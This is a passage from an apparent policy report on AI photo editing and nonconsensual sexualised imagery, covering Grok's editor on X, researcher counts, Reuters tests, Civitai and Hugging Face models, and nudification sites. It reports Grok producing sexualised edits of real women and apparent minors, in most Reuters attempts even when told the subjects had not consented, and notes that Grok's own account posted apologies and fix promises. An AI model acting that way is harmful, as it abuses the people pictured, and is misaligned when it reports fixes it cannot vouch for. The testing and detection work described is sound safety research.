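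By November 2026, people were making 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the filters wrongly refused one request for every thousand pictures made, there would be 4 million false refusals a week. If one picture in 100,000 came from a prompt as hostile as those in the September test, Sunburst's rate would let through about 440 unsafe pictures a week. Both starting rates are invented, and only OpenAI has the records to replace them with real ones.

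OpenAI has published more about another of its filters. In November 2026, it released a model card (OpenAI, 2026) for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card includes a section on precision, the share of flagged images that really belong to the category. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) called this a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers. They argued that the figures would help others use the classifier well and improve it. The same measure for photo edits would show how many of the requests OpenAI refuses are harmless.

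## Grok's photo editing on X in the winter of 2025–26

OpenAI screens each edit before showing it to the customer, who then decides whether to publish it. In December 2025, X (formerly Twitter) gave its users an image editor with far weaker checks and a public audience. The editor used Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own servers. xAI also owns X, so one company controlled the model, the edit button and the network that spread the results. Within two weeks, people had used Grok to make millions of sexualised images, many from photographs women had posted of themselves.

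### An edit button on other people's photographs

On 25 December Musk invited people to try the editor, with a video of someone adding two children to a photograph of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes how the editor worked. Moving the mouse over a picture brought up an "Edit Image" button and a text box, and Grok returned the altered picture in seconds. The button appeared on everybody's pictures, not just the user's own. X didn't notify the person who had posted the picture or let them opt out.

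By April 2025, users could already edit other people's images with Grok in X's mobile app, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), but only through a menu that few people would have noticed. Users could also reply to someone's post, mention Grok's account and ask for a change, and the account would post the new picture in the same conversation.

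Suppose a woman posts her graduation photo on X. A stranger who wants to humiliate her with Stable Diffusion has to install the software, learn to mask her gown and find a way to show the result to people who know her. With Grok, he only has to type one sentence under her post. The fake appears beneath the original, where her friends and employer may see it before she does.

X's terms of service give the company a licence to adapt and modify what users post, and to pass that right on to others. Roboin suggests that this may cover edits by other users. But the licence concerns rights in the photograph, so it doesn't show that the graduate agreed to appear undressed. If a classmate posted the picture, the graduate never accepted the terms for it.

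AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud (2026) reports in *Grok Unleashed* that 95.3% were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. Many of the posts were only questions, and at least a quarter were requests for an image. Bouchaud also found that some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked for sexualised or degrading versions of the same pictures, and Grok made them.

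### Three weeks

xAI had been courting adult users for months. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content on Grok's own website, and requests to undress people on X grew through December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Another post, quoted in Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, promised that "we" were urgently fixing lapses in safeguards. The chatbot writes that account's posts, so neither one is good evidence of what xAI's staff were doing.

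On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Musk's posts came just before the surge, but the new button and the news coverage must have contributed too.

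X restricted image-making to paying users on 9 January (the night of the 8th, by some accounts). Indonesia blocked Grok on the 10th and Malaysia on the 11th. On the 14th X announced two further measures. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the announcement. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user, including subscribers. In countries where such images are illegal, X would also stop all users from generating them through the account or Grok's other features on X.

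### How many images

Outsiders could count the images Grok made because it posted them publicly on X. They can't do this for images made with ChatGPT or with a model on a home computer. Three organisations examined large samples of Grok's images.

| Count by | Period | Images examined | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, collected without a content filter | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 100 images checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
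| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random from 4.6 million | OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised |

TechSpot reported a fourth count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, of about 6,700 images an hour over a single day in early January. The newspaper's estimate works out to about 8,300 an hour and the Center's to 11,400. These rates are fairly close, given that the counts used different dates and definitions.

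Musk sued the Center, a British non-profit, in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. The dispute is a reason to read the Center's definitions closely, but The New York Times's estimate, based on a much larger sample, was of a similar order of magnitude.

The larger uncertainty is how many of the images were made from real people's photographs without consent. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual poses and more explicit content. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center did not look at the requests, so its total mixes edited photographs with pictures that Grok made from text alone. The total would also include a picture of someone who asked to see himself in swimming trunks, or the one of Musk in a bikini. The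 number of nonconsensual edits is therefore smaller than the estimated 3 million sexualised images, by an unknown amount.

Some evidence suggests that the amount left over is large. AI Forensics found that only 6% of the images it analysed showed public figures, and that the most common words in the requests included "her", "remove" and "clothing". Conger and colleagues found that the women included influencers, actresses and others who appeared to be ordinary users. CIR's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 abusive requests from 7 January and found that 72% concerned images of women, though a sample of abusive requests can't show how common abuse was.

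The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate of the total as 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics, which covered an earlier week and counted only images of people in minimal attire, found 30 images of girls or young women in a sample of the same size.

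Some later writers have presented the figure as more certain than it is. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's number is an estimate rather than a minimum, and its definition includes swimwear, which may not meet the legal test for abuse material in every country. Even the low end of the range would be a dreadful number of images for eleven days.

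### Charging for the editor

X said that limiting the editor to subscribers would keep anonymous users from abusing it. This argument has some merit, because a payment card usually connects an account to a name and a subscriber has money to lose. Midjourney relied on similar reasoning when it opened its photo editor to long-standing members first, but it also had a moderator that examined each edit.

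TechSpot reported that X's paywall applied to requests made in public replies to Grok, while free users could still edit pictures elsewhere on X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) adds that the separate Grok app remained free. Leaving the app open to people who hadn't given a name is hard to reconcile with the stated purpose of having a name behind every edit.

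Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Lawfare objected that Musk charged for the image model when he could have taken it offline while xAI fixed it. AI Forensics found that verified accounts, which on X are mostly paid, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

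The paywall substantially reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. But if subscribers had carried on as before, 22% of the earlier output would have remained, which is more than 100,000 images a day and about three times the rate before Musk's bikini picture. The charge that X was selling the ability to undress people is fair for those few days. It's less clear that X set out to profit from it, since the paywall turned away most of the feature's users.

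### Rules about people and places

The rule of 14 January addressed the harm more directly by restricting edits based on what they did to a real person. A subscriber could still add a lamp to a photo of a living room or a hat to a photo of a friend. The rule was narrower than OpenAI's in 2022, when the company refused every photograph with a realistic face.

X had probably begun to filter requests before it announced the rule. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Charging for the tool would reduce the number of images, but there's no obvious reason why it would change that share so much.

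A rule against revealing clothing has to define which clothes it covers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. AI Forensics argues that the usual definitions miss other serious intrusions, such as removing a Muslim woman's hijab. The rule also blocks legitimate uses. Grok would refuse a woman who wants to see how a swimsuit looks on her, or a swimwear photographer with a signed release from the model, just as it would refuse the stranger under the graduation photograph.

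X knew which account had posted each picture, so it could have separated many of these cases by letting people edit only pictures in their own posts. This wouldn't have proved consent, since people post photographs of others and a determined stranger can save a picture and upload it again. But it would have stopped people from editing a picture in one step under someone else's post, while preserving most ordinary uses.

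X later moved some way in this direction. In April 2026 it added a new photo editor to the window where users write posts, which lets them edit pictures by written instruction and blur parts of them, according to Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*. Users also noticed a setting that blocks Grok from altering the images they upload (AInauten's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*). X had not announced the setting, so it mainly protects people who already know about the problem and look for it.

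Grok's country-by-country limits followed the law more openly than any other limit on image editing so far. In the UK, where making explicit deepfakes is a crime, users who asked for one got a message that Grok couldn't generate that kind of image. SC Media's *California probes xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes* reports that Musk had said standards would "vary in other regions" according to each country's laws.

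Blocking by country is a common way to comply with a law, but it works poorly for photographs of people. According to X's announcement, the block depends on where the user generates the image. If the graduate lives in Leeds and the stranger lives somewhere without such a law, the British block doesn't apply to him, and he can get her photograph as easily as someone in Britain can. Many of these edits may also have been lawful where people made them. The US federal Take It Down Act, for example, covers nudity and explicit sexual images, which may not include a picture of someone in a bikini.

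### What reporters found afterwards

The new restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. TechSpot reported The Verge's finding that free accounts in the UK could still produce sexualised edits of real women. On 21 January, Desmarais (2026) reported that AI Forensics had since analysed two thousand conversations between users and Grok, and that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Much of that may have been lawful material about invented adults. AI Forensics also found fakes of politicians and images of people it suspected were minors, and passed its findings to the French authorities.

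Reuters ran a more controlled test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed, asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and said the people pictured had not consented. In mid-January Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts. Of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok in 31 that the person was vulnerable, and had said in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person.

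In a second round at the end of January, 29 of 43 attempts succeeded, or 67%, down from 82% in the first round. The drop is small enough to be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. When an attempt failed, Grok often returned an error or a picture of someone else. Only seven responses described the request as inappropriate.

The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Hosted editors usually have no way to check consent, but here the user had said there was none, so no check was needed. The rivals' refusals show that software of the time could act on such a statement.

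In June WIRED still found sexualised fakes of famous women, including the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The pictures disappeared soon afterwards. In April, after a similar report by NBC, X's safety team had said that it prohibited the use of its tools "to undress real people".

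### Musk's defence

Capture's *X (formally Twitter) allows in-app Grok AI image manipulation* reports that Musk called the outcry an "excuse for censorship". When California opened its investigation, he said Grok was meant to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, of the kind seen in R-rated films.

This is a reasonable standard for adult content. Sexual images of invented adults are legal in many countries and don't victimize a real person the way a fake of a classmate does. Other companies' stricter rules can get in the way of legitimate work, as the lingerie photographers on Adobe's forum found. Political satire also depends on altering pictures of real people without their permission, and about a third of the public figures in AI Forensics' sample were politicians. A president hardly needs a company to block every unflattering edit. xAI has since sued Minnesota over such limits.

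But Musk's standard rules out most of what caused the outcry, because those images showed real people, such as the graduate. His defence is a good answer to people who wanted Grok to refuse all sexual content, but it does not explain why Grok undressed real women in photos on request, or why it kept making sexualised pictures of Reuters' reporters after X announced a rule against such images.

Musk also argued that the user is responsible. Anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Punishing users makes sense, and X said it removed such material, suspended accounts and worked with the police. But the comparison with uploading fails in one respect, because a person who uploads a fake has already made it elsewhere, whereas on X the company's model made the picture and the company's account published it.

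Musk also blamed a vulnerability in Grok, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. He said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. This doesn't directly contradict the counts, which included children in bikinis and transparent clothes.

### The investigations by December 2026

Governments that blocked Grok got the quickest response. X announced its rule on real people four days after Indonesia's block and three days after Malaysia's, although by then it was also under pressure from Britain, California and the EU. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after the announcement, but Reuters' tests suggest that the two governments relied on a promise that covered only part of the service.

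California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent a letter ordering X and Grok to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. The letter was a demand, not a finding that a company had broken the law, and the office told Reuters that its investigation was "still very much underway". Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent nonconsensual explicit images.

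Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January. On 3 February it determined that xAI, unlike X, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act regulates services where users come across each other's content, so a chatbot that makes a picture for one person in private can fall outside it. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and its version of Grok with their own accounts.

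On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. In early December the case was still open, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision against X. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to order a site blocked.

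The European Commission opened an inquiry on 26 January 2026 to decide whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, as the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". On 3 December the Commission had still not reached a decision. By then the EU's new ban on nudification tools, which the episode had helped to bring about, was taking effect.

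AI Forensics warned in January that the Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's separate app and website, so pressure on X could leave the same features available through them. App stores could have acted on the separate app immediately. Apple and Google had removed other companies' nudification apps, but in late January both still offered Grok, despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other campaigners.

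### A hosted model that few people were watching

xAI could see and refuse any request sent to Grok, but for two weeks its servers carried out huge numbers of requests to undress women in photos. Many people regard hosted models as safer than local ones because the company running them has this control.

In one respect, hosting made things worse than local software would have. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, people without the skill to make a fake had to ask someone else and wait, whereas everyone on X could use Grok. At the rate The New York Times estimated, Grok posted as many sexualised images of women in about three hours as the researchers found fakes on the board in 41 days. The board's fakes were probably more explicit on average, so the two totals don't measure equal harm.

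Because xAI hosted Grok, it could also add filters after release. Within a fortnight of its decision to do so, the share of revealing images on X fell by more than half. Stability AI could not restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion 1 that people had already downloaded. Images already published on X were harder to remove. Of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January, and some that X had taken down were still available at their direct URLs.

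The other hosted services may have failures that outsiders haven't seen, because their customers' pictures are private. But when Reuters gave the same requests to four companies that ran their models on their own servers, only one carried them out. Running a model on its own servers allows a company to check edits, but someone has to build and maintain the checks. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle.

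## Open editing models, the sites that share them and the services built on them

A single company could have refused every request to Grok, but several people and companies often share control of an open-weight model. A developer publishes the weights, a model-sharing site stores them, and anyone who rents a server can build an app around them. Each can refuse to do its part, but often only the app's owner handles the photographs being edited.

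Suppose a man who runs a photo shop wants to restore customers' old pictures through a website. He could pay OpenAI for each edit, but OpenAI's filters would apply to the pictures. If he instead rents a server and runs an open-weight editor on it, he decides what the site refuses.

### Editors from Black Forest Labs and Alibaba

Black Forest Labs, whose co-founder Robin Rombach led the research behind Stable Diffusion, released the weights of its editor FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] in June 2025. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-Edit in August, and both companies have since published newer versions. These models edit from a written instruction, but the masking rule also works on them, and Hugging Face's free software includes versions that accept a mask. The shop owner can use a model to remove the creases from a whole print, or confine the edit to one torn corner.

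The new editors are much larger than Stable Diffusion, which needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory in 2022. FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] has 12 billion parameters and Qwen-Image-Edit has about 20 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 24 GB and about 40 GB. Compressed versions lose some quality but fit on a good home graphics card. Many people would still rather use a website that runs the model for them, so even a model that anyone can download may run largely on servers.

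### Which safeguards survive a download

In its model card for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], Black Forest Labs reports that it filtered sexual material out of the training data. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known images of child abuse. It then trained the model further to keep it from producing such images or non-consensual intimate imagery. Before release, it had outsiders try to get the model to produce either. The licence requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or review the results by hand.

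Alibaba's technical report on Qwen-Image lists a filter for sexual and violent pictures among the steps in cleaning the model's training data. The company released the editor under the Apache licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use a model for.

Data filtering and safety training affect a model's weights, so every copy starts with those safeguards, but further training can undo them. Alibaba reported filtering data for its video model Wan, yet Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5% of the videos on the message board they studied to Wan.

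As with Stable Diffusion, a filter supplied with the weights works only if the operator runs it. Operators must still run a filter after downloading the weights, but Black Forest Labs has to find out who isn't doing so. The company says it may check on operators it knows about. That could include the photo shop, which is easy to identify, but not an anonymous website.

The duty isn't very burdensome for the shop owner. If a filter stops a 1962 picture of a toddler in a paddling pool, he can look at the picture himself and finish the repair. Large companies that process millions of images can't check each one by hand.

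### Who can refuse at each link

In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) drew on more than a hundred sources to identify eleven kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images, from training datasets and models to search engines, app stores and payment processors. They argue that efforts against one technology often fail because another model or app soon replaces the one taken down. They also note that several US state laws punish the "creation" of such images without making clear who among those involved counts as the creator.

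The table below applies the idea to a masked or written edit.

| Link | What it can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To train on certain pictures, or to release the weights | Cannot recall copies |
| Model-sharing site | To store a model or an add-on for it | People can upload the file elsewhere |
| Company that supplies the servers | To run a tool that has no filter | May not know what its customers run |
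| App or website | A particular photograph or request | May make money from abusive requests |
| Payment firm, app store, search engine or advertising network | To do business with the app or the sharing site | Often cuts off lawful uses too |

One company can fill several of these roles. Hugging Face, for example, stores models and runs tools built on them. But TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) warns businesses that the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company running the model may all be different parties. Trusting the platform is therefore not the same as checking the tool.

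### Files that teach a model one person's face

People often adapt an open model with a small add-on called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores much of what it has learnt in large grids of numbers. A LoRA leaves each grid W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is 3,072 × 3,072, it holds about 9.4 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 98,000, roughly 1% as many. The add-on is therefore quick to train and easy to share. The shop owner might use one that imitates 1950s film stock. Other add-ons teach a model to draw a particular actress.

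Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how many models of real people were in circulation. They began by collecting the details of every model on Civitai, a large model-sharing site, that its maker had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024, about two years after the site opened, there were 34,439 of these, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Four in five were LoRAs. One of the models depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

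The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged 2,083 to be models of identifiable people, 96% of them women. None of the descriptions mentioned that the person had agreed.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their counts don't show what people did with the models. Some people probably made ordinary fan art. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to omit such tags.

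Money explains little of this activity. Users had tipped the makers of these celebrity models about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents a model. A few people uploaded many of the models, including one who uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented, yet the researchers found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai restricted the pictures people displayed on the site but did not explicitly ban models of people who hadn't consented. Users could upload a model that could generate sexual images as long as the sample pictures were tame.

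On Civitai, 35% of the FLUX variants depicted real people, compared with 14% on Hugging Face. The stricter rule may have made some difference. But the researchers counted only LoRAs on Civitai and all kinds of variants on Hugging Face, which exaggerates the gap, because people mostly use LoRAs to make models of individuals.

### Civitai and the card companies

Civitai could have banned these models at any time, but it did not do so until May 2025, when it was about to lose the ability to take card payments.

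Earlier that year, Civitai had already banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It had also stopped people earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that, despite these changes, the site would pause card payments from 23 May, leaving users unable to buy memberships or Buzz, the credits they spend on making images.

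On 22 May, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, including those suitable for children. It called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but the deadline came from the payment firms.

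The ban has a clearer commercial cause than most limits on image editing. One strength is that nobody has to prove a model's maker meant harm or lacked consent. But the ban is very broad. Its wording would also stop a cartoonist from sharing a model for drawing the prime minister, or an actress from sharing one of her own face. Hawkins and colleagues had suggested that sites ask for evidence of consent, which would have allowed the actress's model but required someone to check each claim.

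Payment firms do not necessarily distinguish between real and invented people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July a second site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities, again under pressure from processors. A payment firm can act against lawful sexual images of invented adults by ending a contract, while a public regulator that wanted to ban them would usually have to find a legal basis and defend the decision in court.

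The same summer, Stability AI changed its acceptable use policy to prohibit, from 31 July 2025, using its models to make sexually explicit content, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). To comply, Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its own image generator. With servers and a reputation to protect, Civitai had to respond within days, unlike people running their own copies at home.

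### Where the banned models went

By July 2025, users had uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 models that Civitai had banned, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that when journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of models, it removed some but not all of them.

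Cui and colleagues studied 80,366 posts made on the message board from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They collected 4,216 working links to models that people had shared on the board or in guides its users recommended. Publishers described 1,451 of the linked models as sexual, and 864 of those were LoRAs of particular people. Almost all of the sexual models came through a single archive. Nearly every model shared through that archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had been deleted from the original site at least once.

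This is good evidence that deletion often fails, but it doesn't show how often, because Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked and so missed any model that had disappeared completely. Deletion still makes a model harder to find for people who don't know about the archive.

Removing models of individuals matters less when the target isn't famous. Training a LoRA takes about 20 pictures of a person, while current editors and video models can work from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues attributed 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities to SDXL, for which many celebrity LoRAs exist, but only 18.2% of those of other people. On the message board, 75% of the requests concerned people who weren't celebrities. (The software that sorted celebrities from others was right on 88 of 100 test images, so these shares are approximate.)

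A ban like Civitai's therefore protects an actress more than it protects the graduate whose photograph a stranger finds on X. The stranger can alter the graduate's photograph with a general-purpose editor, so no one needs to upload a model of her face.

### Nine leading tools on Hugging Face

Bouchaud and Semenzin's *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) studied this kind of editor for AI Forensics, the non-profit that had counted Grok's images. It looked at Hugging Face's Spaces, small apps that let visitors run a model in their browser window without installing anything. Hugging Face hosted 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. The study had three parts, each with a different sample.

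In one part of the study, the researchers tested the models behind the top nine tools in Hugging Face's "Image Editing" category, as ranked by default on 25 June. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a short, plain request to undress her, without trying to get around any safeguards. Seven of the nine did so. The sample was small, but these were the tools a visitor would see first.

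In another part of the study, the researchers looked for filters by collecting the most popular Spaces for 14 tasks, up to 100 for each, and having a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked the finished picture, mostly with the same safety checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion. None checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph.

Some coverage conflated these two results. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reported that Hugging Face enforces its ban on non-consensual imagery on just 3% of the tools. The figure counts filters that the makers of Spaces had added, not enforcement by Hugging Face. It also leaves out safeguards outside the Space's code, such as the safety training in a model's weights. Two of the nine models didn't undress the woman, so some of those safeguards may have worked.

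For the third part, the researchers published their own editing Spaces and recorded the requests. The Spaces returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50 in the week, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

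Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a low estimate of the share of explicit requests that such tools receive, because they had not advertised their own tool for sexual use. The figure could also be too high for editing tools in general. A person who wants to remove the background from a product photo can use almost any editor, while someone whom ChatGPT has refused has to keep looking and is more likely to try an unknown tool. People who got the error message may also have reworded a request and sent it again. The researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, which protected users' privacy but makes it impossible to tell how many people made the 1,081 requests. It's also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people.

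Even if three-quarters of the sexual requests were repeats from the same people, more than 40% of the remaining requests would still be sexual. The non-sexual requests included restoring an old picture, which the photo shop's customers also want.

### Whether Hugging Face could filter its tools

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. A letter from US Senator Maggie Hassan, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites press reports of the company's reply to the study. According to those reports, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some developers of editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning results across the platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked the company what it had tried and what part each company in the chain played in preventing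 misuse.

Hugging Face's answer is partly true. Spaces run code that other people write, and that code can handle a picture in any way. A filter built for one Space may therefore fail to find the prompt in another.

In August, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) described a different approach, which tests each tool before people misuse it. The system sends a Space a picture of a clothed person with a request to undress them, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches. The face check matters because a nude picture of an invented person isn't an intimate image of anybody. Of the 55 trending editing Spaces, 83% used a common toolkit that lets other software operate them automatically. The system found several Spaces that could undress people.

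The prototype shows that Hugging Face could do a good deal without a universal filter. It doesn't refute the company's claim, because it inspects tools rather than filtering individual requests. The two researchers acknowledge several weaknesses, such as an arbitrary threshold for deciding that two faces match. Their system also misses degrading pictures in which the person stays dressed.

Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do with the tools that fail. Removing every editor that can undress someone could eliminate most of the leading editors, which people also use on old photographs. Requiring the editors' makers to add a filter would preserve more of the ordinary uses. Hugging Face already distributes a suitable filter for free, although, like any filter, it would wrongly refuse some pictures.

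Defenders of open-source software argue that a repository isn't a nudification service. As The Next Web summarises their case, Hugging Face doesn't build these tools or sell them for this purpose, and a rule that held it responsible would also apply to any company that stores other people's code. This argument is strong for model files, which Hugging Face stores. It is weaker for Spaces, many of which Hugging Face runs on its own machines, because the platform then supplies the computing power as well as the file when someone uses one to undress a woman in a photo.

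Governments have started to treat model-hosting platforms as able to refuse harmful models. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares these platforms to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers". After it raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require uploaders to take steps against the use of their models for child exploitation material. The company has to enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

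### Ten websites on 2 December 2026

Some services built on open editing models are websites that exist to undress people in photos. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested the ten most visited on the morning of 2 December, when the EU's ban on such sites took effect, and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). Similarweb, a traffic-measurement firm, estimates that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU.

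The testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated photograph to avoid using a real person's picture. None of the ten sites rejected it on content grounds. Eight began to undress the figure without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seems to be a box or pop-up, which anyone can tick, where users confirm that they have the person's consent.

The test uses a synthetic photograph, so a site could claim that it accepted the picture because it recognised that no real person was in it. That seems unlikely for sites with such basic precautions, but a test like this can't rule it out. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legally protected way to test them with pictures that real people have donated.

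At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen. The label doesn't show which version they used or whether anyone had retrained it. If the label is accurate, the photo shop could be running a related model.

### Open does not mean unfiltered

Publishing a model's weights determines who may run it, but whoever runs it decides whether anyone checks the photographs. People who contrast "open" models with "safe" hosted ones treat these two separate facts as one.

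| | Effective checks | Few or no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on a company's servers | ChatGPT | Grok on X at New Year 2026 |
| Open model on a company's servers | The photo shop, if its owner uses a filter | The nudification sites that use Qwen |
| Open model on a home computer | A family that keeps the safety checker on | Someone who runs the model without it |

A closed model's developer has a chance to refuse requests, while open weights let others run the model without any checks. But using a nudification website is more like using ChatGPT than running a model locally, because customers need no graphics card or skill and the photograph is uploaded to a stranger's server. The person in the photograph has no idea who keeps a copy.

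A website's owner depends on other companies in ways that a person running a model at home doesn't. Indicator found that the ten sites still relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. Any of these companies could stop serving them, as Civitai's card processor stopped serving Civitai. Regulators also have some power over the owners. After an official warning from eSafety, the provider of three of the most widely used nudification services withdrew them from Australia, where they had received about 100,000 visits a month.

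## Wrongly refused edits and the test with head coverings

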